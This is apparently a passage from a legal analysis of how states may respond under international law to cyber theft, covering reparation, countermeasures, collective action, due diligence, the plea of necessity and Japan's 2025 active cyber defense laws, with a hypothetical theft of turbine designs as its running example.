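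Copying files seems closer to the factory case. If the thief broke a rule against entering the victim's network, that breach ended when the thief left, and keeping the copies is an effect of it. The answer could be different for embassy papers, which are legally inviolable wherever they are. A state bound by that rule could arguably be in continuing breach for as long as it keeps and reads the copies.

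If malware is still sending out files, the responsible state has something to stop. The same may be true after a series of thefts, because the Commission applies the duty to stop to repeated violations that suggest more will follow. A victim state with evidence of a campaign should therefore plead the whole campaign, not just the latest intrusion.

The victim state can still take countermeasures to obtain reparation after the breach has ended. The Commission reasoned that a state would otherwise be immune from countermeasures once its wrongful act was over, however serious the act was and even if the state refused to repair the injury. A state that could complete a cyber theft in one night would then be almost completely protected from countermeasures.

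### What reparation means for copied data

Restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, is in principle the first form of reparation. A state that seized paper documents can give them back, but returning copied files would restore nothing, because the owner lost secrecy and control over who uses the data. Restitution would therefore require the responsible state to delete every copy, as Timor-Leste wanted Australia to do, and not to use what the copies contained.

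Deletion is hard to verify. The thief may keep a backup, and deleting the files does not erase what its engineers have already learned from them. Article 35 does not require restitution that is materially impossible, or that would impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit over compensation. If the thief has published a trade secret, for example, it cannot make the information secret again. But legal or practical difficulty does not make restitution impossible, and a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. It cannot refuse to delete its own copies because they are scattered across several agencies, or leave the designs with a manufacturer because no local statute lets it take them back.

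Third parties can complicate restitution. In a 1933 arbitration over the forests of Central Rhodopia, the arbitrator refused to order their return, partly because third parties had since acquired rights in them. The International Law Commission thinks it can matter whether the third party acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. A turbine maker that receives a rival's confidential drawings from an intelligence service, for example, would find it very hard to show that it had acted this way.

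A promise not to use the data could count as part of restitution, since it returns some control to the owner. It could also count as an assurance of non-repetition, although such assurances normally concern future breaches. The victim would have a stronger case for countermeasures if it called the promise restitution, because the Commission doubts that a state could often justify countermeasures merely to obtain an assurance or an apology.

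If the thief refuses to delete the files, the victim may want to enter its network and delete them itself. Under Article 49, countermeasures are meant to induce the other state to comply, and deleting the files directly does not clearly count as inducement. Dias thinks the word "induce" is broad enough to include securing compliance directly. Several governments used similar language in their comments on the drafts, and direct action may sometimes be the only effective option. This reading seems reasonable when the victim deletes only the stolen copies, since that gives it no more than the thief already owed it. It is harder to accept if the operation also destroys the thief's own data. Deleting stolen AI model weights raises further questions, discussed later.

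Compensation covers financial damage that restitution does not repair, including damage to the victim state's companies. The cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding a network should qualify, because the Commission accepts reasonable spending to repair or limit the damage. When a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing it. The Soviet Union settled for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the claim, without admitting liability. A state might not recover everything it spends. In a case about Guinea's unlawful arrest of the ship *Saiga*, the tribunal refused to award compensation for the time the flag state's officials had spent on the matter, because that was part of their normal work. A state that stole data could make the same argument about the salaries of the victim government's cybersecurity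 staff.

The owner's lost profits are usually the largest item and the hardest to prove. Tribunals have awarded future profits mainly where contracts or a long record of business showed what the owner would have earned. They have rejected speculative claims, including one from a newly established business with no record of earnings. A manufacturer that loses signed orders to a cheaper copy of its turbine therefore has good evidence, but one that has not yet sold its new model has much less, even if it spent heavily on the design. Compensation does not include punitive damages, so the victim cannot recover more than its provable loss, however brazen the theft.

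Satisfaction is a remedy for injuries that cannot be valued in money. It may consist of an acknowledgment of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but it may not humiliate the responsible state. A court's finding of a breach can be sufficient satisfaction, as the ICJ's declaration against Britain was in the Corfu Channel case.

If spies copy a foreign ministry's cables and nobody loses money, the victim state may be able to claim only deletion of the copies and an apology. The Commission considers it "highly unlikely" that a victim could properly take countermeasures over a missing apology once the other state had stopped and offered compensation, but it treats this as a question of proportionality. With stolen cables there may be nothing to compensate, so some countermeasures could be lawful, though they would probably have to be mild.

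### Proportionality in two disputes

Under Article 51, countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. They need not match the injury exactly. The main authority for this flexible approach is the 1978 arbitration described in IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016). Pan American planned to fly from the US west coast to Paris with a stop in London, where passengers would change to a smaller plane. France blocked the service, objecting that a 1946 agreement did not allow the change of planes. The United States moved to stop Air France from flying to Los Angeles at all.

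The American measure was economically harsher than the French one, but the arbitrators found it was not "clearly disproportionate". They considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar aviation agreements with many other countries and the French position could have affected its policy toward all of them. They admitted that they could judge proportionality only approximately. One of the three, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

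In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found a countermeasure unlawful even though the other state had clearly broken its obligations. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams together on the Danube, but Hungary unjustifiably abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia then diverted the river on its own side. The Court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it gave Czechoslovakia control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. It based this decision mainly on the kind of right Hungary lost, not on a comparison of costs.

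A state that has lost valuable secrets can use the aviation case to argue that its injury goes beyond the financial loss. For example, plans for a submarine's sonar may have no market price, yet their loss could weaken the victim's defense for decades. But this argument has limits, because nearly every victim of theft can say that a principle is at stake. If that alone justified a much harsher response, Article 51 would restrain very little.

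The disagreement over sovereignty also affects how much a victim state may do in response, because countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury caused by the breach. If any unauthorized access is unlawful, the victim can count the value of everything the intruder copied. If an intrusion is unlawful only when it causes damage, the responsible state can argue that the injury is limited to the cost of repairing the servers, even if the stolen data was worth billions.

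The United States and Denmark say that countermeasures in cyberspace must be necessary as well as proportionate, though Dias finds it unclear what they mean by "necessary". One strict reading would allow countermeasures only if milder means, such as going to a tribunal, were unavailable. This would rarely stop a victim of espionage from taking countermeasures, because it usually has no court to go to.

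### How far a measure must be reversible

Countermeasures are temporary, and Article 49 requires a state to choose, as far as possible, measures that allow it to resume its obligations later. The state does not have to undo every loss the measures cause. If it suspends a foreign airline's landing rights for six months, the airline will never recover the ticket sales, but flights can resume the day after a settlement.

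If several effective measures are available, the victim state should choose one that it can reverse. Blocking access to a server is safer than wiping it, and freezing money is safer than confiscating it. Dias argues that confiscation is sometimes reversible because a government could pay the money back. That is true in theory, but less so once the government has spent the money on the victims. She also warns that hard-to-reverse measures can easily become punishment.

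### Obligations that countermeasures cannot suspend

Article 50 bars countermeasures that breach certain obligations. A victim state must still respect the ban on the threat or use of force, fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside even by treaty. The theft of secrets, however valuable, therefore does not justify using armed force against the hackers.

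Human rights also limit the economic pressure a victim state may apply. The Commission relies on a UN committee's distinction between pressing a country's rulers to obey the law and making its most vulnerable people suffer. It also cites the treaty rule that no people may be "deprived of its own means of subsistence". A freeze on a ministry's investments is easier to defend than one that stops the state from buying medicine.

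Countermeasures must respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives, even if spies ran the theft from an embassy. The ICJ took this position in the Tehran hostages case, where it held that diplomatic law has its own remedies for abuse, such as expulsion. The International Law Commission adds that diplomats would otherwise become "resident hostages" for their government's conduct. A victim state may restrict lesser diplomatic privileges as a countermeasure, as long as it leaves inviolability and immunity intact.

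The victim must also continue to follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies to the dispute. For example, if an aviation treaty provides for arbitration, a state that suspends flights under it cannot also refuse to arbitrate. Some treaties also restrict countermeasures themselves. WTO members that want redress for a breach of WTO law must use the WTO's procedures and obtain authorization before they retaliate. A victim that claims a theft violated TRIPS therefore cannot impose tariffs in response without that authorization. If the victim instead claims a violation of its sovereignty, it is less clear that it must use the WTO's procedures, but the tariffs would still break trade rules and the other state could challenge them at the WTO.

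### Demand, notice and secret countermeasures

Before taking countermeasures, a victim state must meet two requirements under Article 52. It must demand that the responsible state stop and make reparation, and it must give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can do both in the same message. The demand has the firmer basis in case law, since the tribunals in *Naulilaa*, the aviation dispute and the Danube case all supported it. The demand informs the responsible state of the claim so that it can comply.

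Article 52 makes an exception for "urgent countermeasures" needed to preserve the victim's rights. The Commission had in mind bank accounts, which a state could empty within minutes if it learned of a coming freeze, so the victim may freeze them before explaining why. Read strictly, the exception removes only the duty to give notice and offer negotiations. The victim would still have to demand compliance, but could do so in general terms without revealing its plans.

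Governments disagree about whether a state must give notice before taking countermeasures against a cyber operation. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that Britain was not always legally obliged to give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, because international law could not require it to expose sensitive capabilities. Israel also denied in 2020 that there was an absolute duty to notify. France and the Netherlands published positions in 2019 that accepted a general duty to notify but allowed exceptions when a state must act urgently to protect its rights.

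The United States has put more weight on the demand that a victim state makes before taking countermeasures. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the law generally requires this demand and that what counts as sufficient depends on the circumstances. In 2020, Paul Ney noted that states disagreed about whether notice was necessary in every cyber case. Canada said in 2022 that state practice would have to define the duty to give notice more precisely.

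The argument from urgency is strong if the victim finds its files on a server from which the thief is about to pass them on. A warning would let the thief move them, and the chance of restitution would disappear. The exception in Article 52 seems to fit this case well. The argument is much weaker if the thief distributed the files a year ago, because a few days' notice would then do the victim little harm.

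Secrecy is a separate argument from urgency, although governments often combine them. If notice would let the target close the security hole that the victim plans to use, the countermeasure would fail, and the Commission includes the right to take countermeasures among the rights that urgent action may preserve. Wright's argument goes further by protecting capabilities for future use, which does not preserve rights in the current dispute. It therefore needs support from custom outside Article 52, and state positions are too divided to provide much. Dias thinks the existing rules can already accommodate rapid and covert responses. But a state that never learns why its server stopped working does not know what it must do to restore it, so even a secret operation should normally come with some kind of demand.

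### When countermeasures must end

The victim must end its countermeasures as soon as the responsible state has stopped the breach and made reparation. It must also suspend them if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. The Commission reasons that the victim can then ask the judges for temporary protection instead.

A victim state must suspend countermeasures once the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind the parties. A theft is often over by the time the victim responds, so the responsible state could stop countermeasures by agreeing to go to court. The tribunal must already exist, so a promise to appoint arbitrators is not enough. The victim may resume its measures if the other state fails to appear or ignores an order. A government that has denied the theft may not want to go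 to court, because it would have to defend its denial before judges.

### An invented theft of turbine designs

In a hypothetical case, an army unit of state B breaks into a manufacturer in state A and copies turbine designs worth $2 billion. It then corrupts the company's servers, which stops production for ten days and costs $40 million. A has strong evidence against the unit and can attribute the operation to B because the unit is an organ of B. The damage gives A a plausible claim that B breached its sovereignty, even under an effects threshold. A demands that B delete the designs, keep them from its own manufacturers and pay compensation, but B denies everything.

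State A first considers suspending the landing rights of State B's national airline under an aviation treaty. This would breach an obligation State A owes to State B, so the measure is directed at the responsible state. Any financial losses to the airline's passengers and suppliers would be incidental. The purpose is proper if State A says flights will resume when State B meets its demands. State A can reverse the measure by letting the planes land again, and the measure involves no force and affects no embassy. State A has no good reason to skip the notice, since State B can do little to avoid the measure. If the treaty provides for arbitration, State A must take part.

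The only serious question is whether the suspension is proportionate. Suppose the airline earns $100 million a year in revenue from these routes. If the copying was unlawful, a six-month suspension is modest compared with the loss of the designs. If only the server damage was unlawful, B could argue that $50 million in lost revenue exceeds the $40 million injury. A would probably still succeed because the figures are close, especially as the airline also saves fuel and other costs. The answer could change after several years, so A should review the suspension regularly and not treat it as permanent.

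Freezing $2 billion of B's state funds is not necessarily proportionate just because the designs may be worth $2 billion to their owner, since the two figures measure different things. The owner still has the designs and can still sell turbines, so the actual loss depends on what B's manufacturers do with the copies. The freeze leaves B owning the money but unable to use it, which might cost B $80 million a year at an interest rate of 4 percent. That makes the freeze easier to defend, though B could reply that losing access to its reserves in a financial crisis would cost far more than interest.

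The freeze would meet most of the other conditions if A designed it carefully. State immunity is not among the obligations that Article 50 shields from countermeasures, so a countermeasure can in principle excuse a breach of it. A must leave embassy accounts alone and let B pay for essentials such as food and medicine. It can freeze the money before giving notice, because B might otherwise move it, but it should then immediately state its demand and offer to negotiate. It must release the money when B complies. Giving the $2 billion to the manufacturer instead would be hard to reverse, and A would have decided its own claim for compensation without proving the loss. A smaller freeze, based on documented damage, would be much safer.

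Disabling B's power grid would almost certainly be unlawful. It is disputed whether every cyberattack on a grid is a use of force, but one that damages generators or kills hospital patients would probably qualify, and force cannot be justified as a countermeasure. Even a short outage that damaged no equipment would endanger people who depend on electricity, so it could violate their fundamental rights. Any deaths would be irreversible, even if engineers restored the power within hours. If B shares its grid with a neighboring country, A might also breach its obligations to that country, which did nothing wrong.

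The outage would be disproportionate as well, because A would be interfering with the lives of millions of people over a commercial secret. It would also have little to do with getting the designs deleted. A court would probably see an attack of that severity as punishment, even if A said it wanted to put pressure on B. Giving notice would not make the outage lawful, and might let B's engineers prevent it. A might be able to defend a much narrower operation that briefly disabled the computers on which the army unit keeps the designs, if those computers were in B and nothing else depended on them.

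## Help from allies and action against states that shelter hackers

In the turbine example, state A could suspend state B's flights and freeze its money. A smaller victim might have no way to put similar pressure on B. Its allies may have much more leverage, but B has taken nothing from them. A victim may also trace the theft to private hackers in B's territory but be unable to link them to B's government.

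### Joint sanctions and help with a countermeasure

Any state may use retorsion, whether or not the spying injured it. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, ransomware disrupts a country's hospitals, trains and courts. The country asks its allies to jointly accuse the responsible state, ban the hackers from entry and freeze their assets. The allies may do all of this if no treaty or immunity protects the hackers. Jackson and Paddeu (2024) note in *The Countermeasures of Others* that many sanctions probably comply with international law, so states that impose them together are not necessarily taking countermeasures. EU rules allow asset freezes over cyberattacks on countries outside the union.

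Each ally still has to check its own treaties. An ally with a Chinese investment treaty, for example, might breach it by copying an American freeze on a Chinese company's assets.

Allies can also help a victim on its own networks, which breaches no obligation to the attacker. After ransomware attacks in 2022, Costa Rica asked the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft for technical assistance.

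Helping the victim carry out a countermeasure raises a question under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, which makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. Dias argues that a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act in this sense, so an ally that helps with one is not complicit. On this view, an ally could tell A which servers hold the turbine designs, pay for the operation or train the people who will run it. Canada accepts assistance on request but says that only the victim may decide how to respond.

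The help must not itself breach an obligation that the ally owes to B, such as an agreement not to collect intelligence on it. If A's countermeasure is unlawful, for instance because A never demanded that B stop, the ally shares responsibility when it knew of the defect, contributed significantly and was bound by the rule that A broke. Dias counts near certainty and deliberate blindness as knowledge. An ally that supplied a tool for disabling one server would probably not be responsible if A unexpectedly used it on a power grid, but it could be if it kept supplying tools afterward.

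If the ally's own military hackers disable the server, the operation is the ally's act and needs its own justification, even if B notices no difference. The distinction matters to a victim without trained operators, which may be unable to use the intelligence its allies are free to give it.

### What Article 54 leaves open

The ILC Articles give the right to take countermeasures to an "injured State", normally the state to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation or one specially affected by the breach of a shared obligation. In its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, the ICJ said that states owe certain obligations to the international community as a whole and that every state has a legal interest in them. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes* ("toward all"). They include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. A treaty can create a similar obligation among its members, for example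 to protect human rights in a region.

Under Article 48, states that were not injured may demand that a wrongdoer stop breaching such an obligation and repair the injury. One of the hardest questions in drafting the Articles was whether these states may also take countermeasures. In 2000 James Crawford, who then led the Commission's work on the Articles, proposed allowing them to do so at an injured state's request, or without a request after serious breaches of peremptory norms. Many governments objected, fearing that such countermeasures would bypass the UN Security Council, unsettle treaties and give strong states a pretext to act against weak ones.

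Article 54 is the compromise. Under it, the chapter on countermeasures "does not prejudice" the right of these other states to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation. It does not specify whether countermeasures count as lawful measures, because the Commission thought there was too little state practice to decide.

On any reading, Article 54 offers little help to a victim of ordinary espionage. B owes the duty to respect A's sovereignty only to A, so when B hacks a manufacturer in A, it breaches no obligation to A's allies. The CCDCOE reaches this conclusion even for the ransomware attack on hospitals and courts, so it should apply even more clearly to a quiet theft. Austria, which supports countermeasures over breaches of obligations owed to all, says that cyber activities would rarely breach such an obligation.

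If the same campaign also stole from an ally, and B's conduct toward that ally was unlawful, the ally is an injured state too and can take countermeasures for its own injury. A victim looking for partners might therefore do better to help other governments search their networks for signs of the campaign than to argue about Article 54.

### Where governments stand

Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, points out that governments often conflate the claim that any state may respond to the breach of an obligation owed to all with the claim that an ally may respond to any breach if the victim asks. Of the 33 states that had published positions on cyber operations by June 2025, he found only 11 that addressed either claim. The table follows his classification, with some adjustments where the wording is less clear or a government has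 said more elsewhere.

| State | Year | Countermeasures over obligations owed to all | Countermeasures over any breach, at the victim's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2019, 2021 | Not addressed separately | Yes |
| France | 2019, 2023 | No | No |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Not addressed | Open to it in limited cases |
| Canada | 2022 | Not addressed | Not enough support so far |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
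| Poland | 2022 | Yes | Not addressed |
| Denmark | 2023 | Leans toward yes | Unclear |
| Ireland | 2023 | Yes | Probably yes |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Austria | 2024 | Yes | Not addressed |
| Colombia | 2025 | Yes | Not addressed |

A victim of espionage mostly needs the claim in the right-hand column, which few governments support. Costa Rica supports it most clearly. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, raised the idea in May 2019, but she said Estonia was "furthering the position", which sounds more like a proposal than a description of the law. In 2021 Estonia went further and listed countermeasures among the responses that states may take individually or collectively. Ireland refers to "third party or collective countermeasures" without clearly distinguishing the two.

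Delerue counts Canada among the opponents, but Canada seems undecided, because it said only that it does not "to date" see enough practice and *opinio juris*. New Zealand's openness may not help much when hackers only copy data. New Zealand said in its updated 2025 statement, according to CADE, that sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorized intrusion into foreign systems, so it might see no breach to respond to.

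Colombia's statement of February 2025 was the most recent in Delerue's survey. States' positions may still change. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that Slovenia published a position in 2026 and that Estonia has signaled it will revise its own. But the 11 states are a very weak basis for a customary rule, since seven of them belong to the UN's Western group and Dias lists Russia, China, Iran and Brazil among those that still object to countermeasures by states that are not directly injured.

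### The argument for letting allies act

In *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, Schmitt and Watts (2021) defend the Estonian view. A weak state acting alone can't make a powerful one obey the law, so a right that only the victim may use is often worthless. Estonia faced this problem in 2007, when floods of internet traffic disrupted its government, bank and media websites for three weeks. Estonia's allies could use force on its behalf if an attack were grave enough to permit self-defense, so it seems odd that they could not suspend a treaty on its behalf after a lesser attack.

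But the UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defense, and no treaty of similar reach provides for collective countermeasures. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ said that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified countermeasures only by the victim states (El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica), not by the United States. Crawford thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for American help. The American measures also included force, so the judgment is weaker authority against peaceful measures taken at a victim's request.

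Schmitt wrote in 2014 that collective countermeasures were impermissible, and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts took the same view. He says new threats and discussions with government officials changed his mind. He and Watts accept that the law is unsettled and that states have not created a new customary rule. They instead treat the question as one of interpreting the victim's existing right.

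That seems to stretch interpretation too far. If an ally grounds B's airline, it breaks its own aviation treaty with B, even though B has not wronged it. A's right to break its own obligations to B does not obviously allow the ally to do the same. Dias argues that a victim cannot simply delegate its right, because this would take away rights that belong to the responsible state. She does not find enough practice to show that states accept such a transfer. Collective action would also be harder to keep proportionate, since five allies could each take a moderate measure and together do far more harm than the original breach. If A had blamed the wrong state, all five would be acting unlawfully.

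Dias is more sympathetic to countermeasures over obligations owed to all. States that were not directly injured have frozen assets and restricted trade or flights in response to abuses in Myanmar and Syria and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they seldom called these measures countermeasures, and some were probably retorsion or relied on exceptions in trade agreements. The EU's diplomatic service concluded that the sanctions against Russia were countermeasures, while France rejects that description of EU sanctions. Dias thinks the evidence is still insufficient, although the law seems to be moving toward allowing such measures. Even if the law comes to allow them, allies would gain no right to take countermeasures over an ordinary theft of files.

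### When a state tolerates hackers on its territory

Suppose A traces the turbine theft to a criminal group in B but cannot show that B directed or controlled it. B may still be responsible for failing to stop the group, under a duty that lawyers call due diligence. The ICJ said in the Corfu Channel case, about the mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

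CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* applies this to a cyber operation that interferes with an airport's air traffic control system and causes a fatal crash. The victim state traces the operation to servers in another country and urgently asks that country to shut them down. The host replies that its laws do not let it interfere with private infrastructure, but domestic law does not excuse this or any other breach of international law.

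A host state breaches its duty only if the operation comes from or passes through its territory, violates the victim's rights, and has serious consequences for the victim. The operation must also be one that would have been unlawful if the host had carried it out. The host must have known about the operation, or should have known, and must have failed to take feasible steps to stop it. A government that investigates promptly but fails to catch the hackers has not breached the duty, and neither has one that lacks any practical means of stopping them. A victim should send the host the addresses of the servers and a specific request, so that the host cannot later claim it did not know.

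### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

The Tallinn Manual's experts unanimously treated due diligence as binding, and governments including Australia, France, Germany and Japan agree. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO members do too. Britain and the United States think the duty has not become binding in cyberspace, and Israel regards cooperation as only voluntary. New Zealand considered the matter unsettled in 2020, and Canada is still studying it.

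The doubts come partly from a 2015 report by UN government experts, which says that states "should not" knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory. Britain infers from such language that states have not accepted a legal duty. The inference is not very strong, since governments can restate an existing duty in softer terms to reach agreement on a text. Canada itself says that the voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule.

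Israel's objection is harder to answer because it concerns practice as well as wording. Israel has seen no widespread practice that states follow out of legal obligation. The lack of such practice matters less if the general rule from Corfu Channel already covers whatever happens on a state's territory. The hackers and their computers are in B, just as the mines were in Albanian waters. The case for applying an old rule to new technology therefore seems stronger here than in the dispute over remote spying, where the intruder never enters the victim's territory.

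Even a binding duty may not cover copying files. If B could lawfully have copied the turbine designs itself, it breaches no duty by tolerating criminals who copy them. Under an effects threshold, A could probably complain only about the damage to the servers. Under pure sovereignty, it could also complain about the copying if the consequences were serious enough. Losing designs worth $2 billion might be serious enough, but losing a few routine emails would not.

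### What the victim may do to the host

If B has breached the duty, A may take countermeasures to make B act against the hackers. B's breach continues while the operation is under way and B does nothing. A could suspend an aviation treaty, as it could if B had stolen the designs itself. It could also disable the hackers' server in B, because a countermeasure against B can excuse an intrusion on B's sovereignty. The same reasoning could apply to a third country that knows thieves are using a server on its territory and refuses to help.

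The measure must be proportionate to the injury for which the host is responsible. In the air traffic scenario, the victim knocks hundreds of the host's government servers offline, which stops electronic prescriptions, tax filing and transport ticketing. The CCDCOE leaves open whether this is proportionate. The danger of another crash supports the victim's case, but the disrupted services had nothing to do with the host's failure to act. After a theft of designs, such an attack would be much harder to justify than disabling the one server that the thieves used.

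Britain or the United States would have trouble justifying a countermeasure on this basis while denying that the duty binds anyone in cyberspace. They could still use retorsion.

Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) use due diligence to support action by allies as well. They base collective countermeasures on the prohibition of aggression and the due diligence obligations they think follow from it, and propose a four-factor test for using such countermeasures. Since every state has a legal interest in preventing aggression, their argument could strengthen the case for joint action after a very destructive attack. It does not seem to cover copying a company's files, which is far from aggression.

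### Companies that want to hack back

The manufacturer that lost the designs has no right under international law to take countermeasures. Rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual, which Dias cites, reserves them for injured states. If the company's engineers break into a server in B to delete the files, they cannot answer a hacking charge by calling the intrusion a countermeasure. The company can secure its own network, give its government evidence and ask it to act.

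A could have the company carry out a countermeasure on its behalf. The operation would then be A's conduct, and A would have to meet the usual conditions for countermeasures. If A instead tolerates the company's attacks on computers in B, A may be breaching its duty of due diligence, and B could demand that A stop the company.

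## The plea of necessity

A victim state cannot take countermeasures if it does not know who broke into its network. If it traces the intrusion to criminals, its only basis for countermeasures may be the disputed argument that their host state broke international law by failing to stop them. The plea of necessity avoids both problems because it does not depend on who caused the danger or whether anyone broke international law. It can even excuse an act against an innocent state, such as one where the intruders rented a server.

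The International Law Commission gives the *Torrey Canyon* as an example of necessity. The ship, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other attempts to protect the English coast had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested.

Necessity is easy to abuse because it lets a state override the rights of others who have done nothing wrong. In August 1914, as Germany invaded neutral Belgium, its chancellor told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law". To limit such abuse, the Commission worded Article 25 of the ILC Articles in the negative, so that a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets every condition.

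### The conditions in Article 25

The ICJ applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary argued that it had abandoned its part of the project because the dams threatened its environment. The Court accepted that customary law recognizes necessity, though only in exceptional cases, and rejected Hungary's plea. It also held that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

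The state must first have an essential interest at stake. The Commission did not list such interests because they depend on the circumstances, but states have invoked the plea to protect the environment, the safety of civilians and the survival of the state. Financial loss is harder to establish as an essential interest. When the Ottoman Empire fell behind on a debt to Russia, it blamed its desperate finances. The arbitrators accepted the plea in principle but found it "a manifest exaggeration" to claim that paying 6 million francs would have endangered the empire's existence.

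The interest must face a grave and imminent peril, which the state has to establish objectively. A mere possibility of harm is not enough. "Imminent" normally means close in time, though the ICJ said that a distant peril could qualify if it was already "certain and inevitable". The Commission also allows for some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

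Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect the interest, so the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. Cooperation with other states counts as an alternative. The ICJ was not convinced that Hungary had to abandon the dams, since Hungary might have dealt with any problems by other means.

The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. This requires a reasonable comparison of all the interests affected, not just the acting state's view of its own. A government that wipes a foreign server to protect its power grid could fail this test if a hospital network in the other country depends on that server.

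Finally, a state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. The ICJ found that Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation, so its plea would have failed even if it had met the other conditions. Some treaties, such as certain humanitarian conventions, also exclude necessity because they are meant to apply in emergencies.

### Tallinn Rule 26 and the views of governments

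Under Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state may respond to a cyber operation, by cyber or other means, if the operation puts an essential interest in imminent peril and responding is the only way to protect that interest. Sakai (2024), in *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a presentation to a Japanese government panel, explains that a peril is imminent when the state has its last good chance to avert it. A state could therefore act before an attack begins if it is sufficiently certain that one is planned.

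Sakai lists ten emergencies that might justify the plea, including a shutdown of a large power grid, a halt to all rail traffic, altered medical records that endanger public health, and the disabling of an air defense system. In all ten, something stops working or people can no longer rely on it, and none of them is a theft of information.

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations, at least in principle. Germany and the Netherlands say that a state can invoke it before establishing where an operation came from, though Germany adds that states should still try to find out. In Norway's example, hackers use infrastructure in a third country, and the victim state may, under certain conditions, disrupt their operation even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

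These governments do not require physical damage. The Netherlands mentions a loss of access to virtually the entire internet and severe shocks to financial markets as possible grounds for the plea, but excludes mere inconvenience. Germany would set a lower threshold of gravity for interests that are more important to the basic functioning of the state. The Czech Republic says a victim state can invoke the plea before it has assessed the full potential damage.

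Other states are more reserved. France says only that it does not rule out necessity and that any measures would remain peaceful. Sweden expects the plea to be available "only rarely". Switzerland refers to narrowly defined exceptions, and Japan accepts necessity when a state meets the requirements of Article 25.

Some scholars have stronger doubts. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critique of the Tallinn Manual's approach, warns that the growth and speed of malicious cyber activity make abuse of the plea a particular concern. Kurosaki calls the plea "narrow and contested". The concern about abuse seems justified, because a state can plead necessity without identifying a culprit, which leaves strict proof of the peril as the main protection for an innocent state.

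### Japan's active cyber defense laws

Japan may depend on this plea to justify acting against foreign servers. Its parliament passed two active cyber defense laws in May 2025, and the powers to neutralize hostile servers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may enter servers used for attacks and disable or delete malicious programs, and The Record reports that they may do so before an attack has happened.

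According to *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025), Japanese police may act when the need is urgent and they find or suspect an attack that could seriously harm life, health or property if left alone. They can remove the malicious code from a server themselves or tell its administrator to do so. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join them against a highly organized attack from abroad. This requires a serious risk that the failure of important computers will endanger national or public safety, and a special need for the military's skills or information.

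An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. If there is no time, officials can act first and notify the commission afterward. For a server abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister beforehand to check whether the operation complies with international law.

The Japanese government has not committed itself to necessity as the legal ground. In March 2025 the minister responsible for cybersecurity told the Diet only that international law permits such operations in certain situations. In its 2024 report, *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言*, the government's expert panel considered necessity easier to use in practice than countermeasures, which require proof of an earlier breach and a response proportionate to the injury. When officials act to prevent an attack, there may not yet be an injury to compare the response with.

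Japan may not always need to plead necessity. The panel thought that some operations would break no rule, and an official told the Diet that the government did not expect the operations to damage servers or seriously impair their normal functions. If an operation violates sovereignty only when its effects are serious enough, deleting only the malware might be lawful. New Zealand said in 2025 that sovereignty does not prevent states from taking necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive effects. But African Union members consider any unauthorized access unlawful, so Japan would need a justification for entering a server in one of their countries.

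The government's example shows how difficult it can be to judge whether a threat is imminent. Officials find malware on an internet-connected device in Japan. It has not done anything yet, but it regularly contacts the attacker's control server, so the attacker could launch an attack at any moment. Yamaguchi thinks this could satisfy the imminence requirement. He contrasts it with malware whose trigger and likely effects are unknown, for which earlier scholars found the case for necessity weak.

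An intruder's ability to attack at any time does not by itself mean that an attack is imminent. An intruder might keep access to a power company's systems for years in case of war. If that access alone made the peril imminent, a government could invoke necessity throughout those years. But if the government has to wait for a sign that an attack is coming, it may have only seconds to respond. Evidence that the intruder has started preparing to use the access would make the plea much more convincing.

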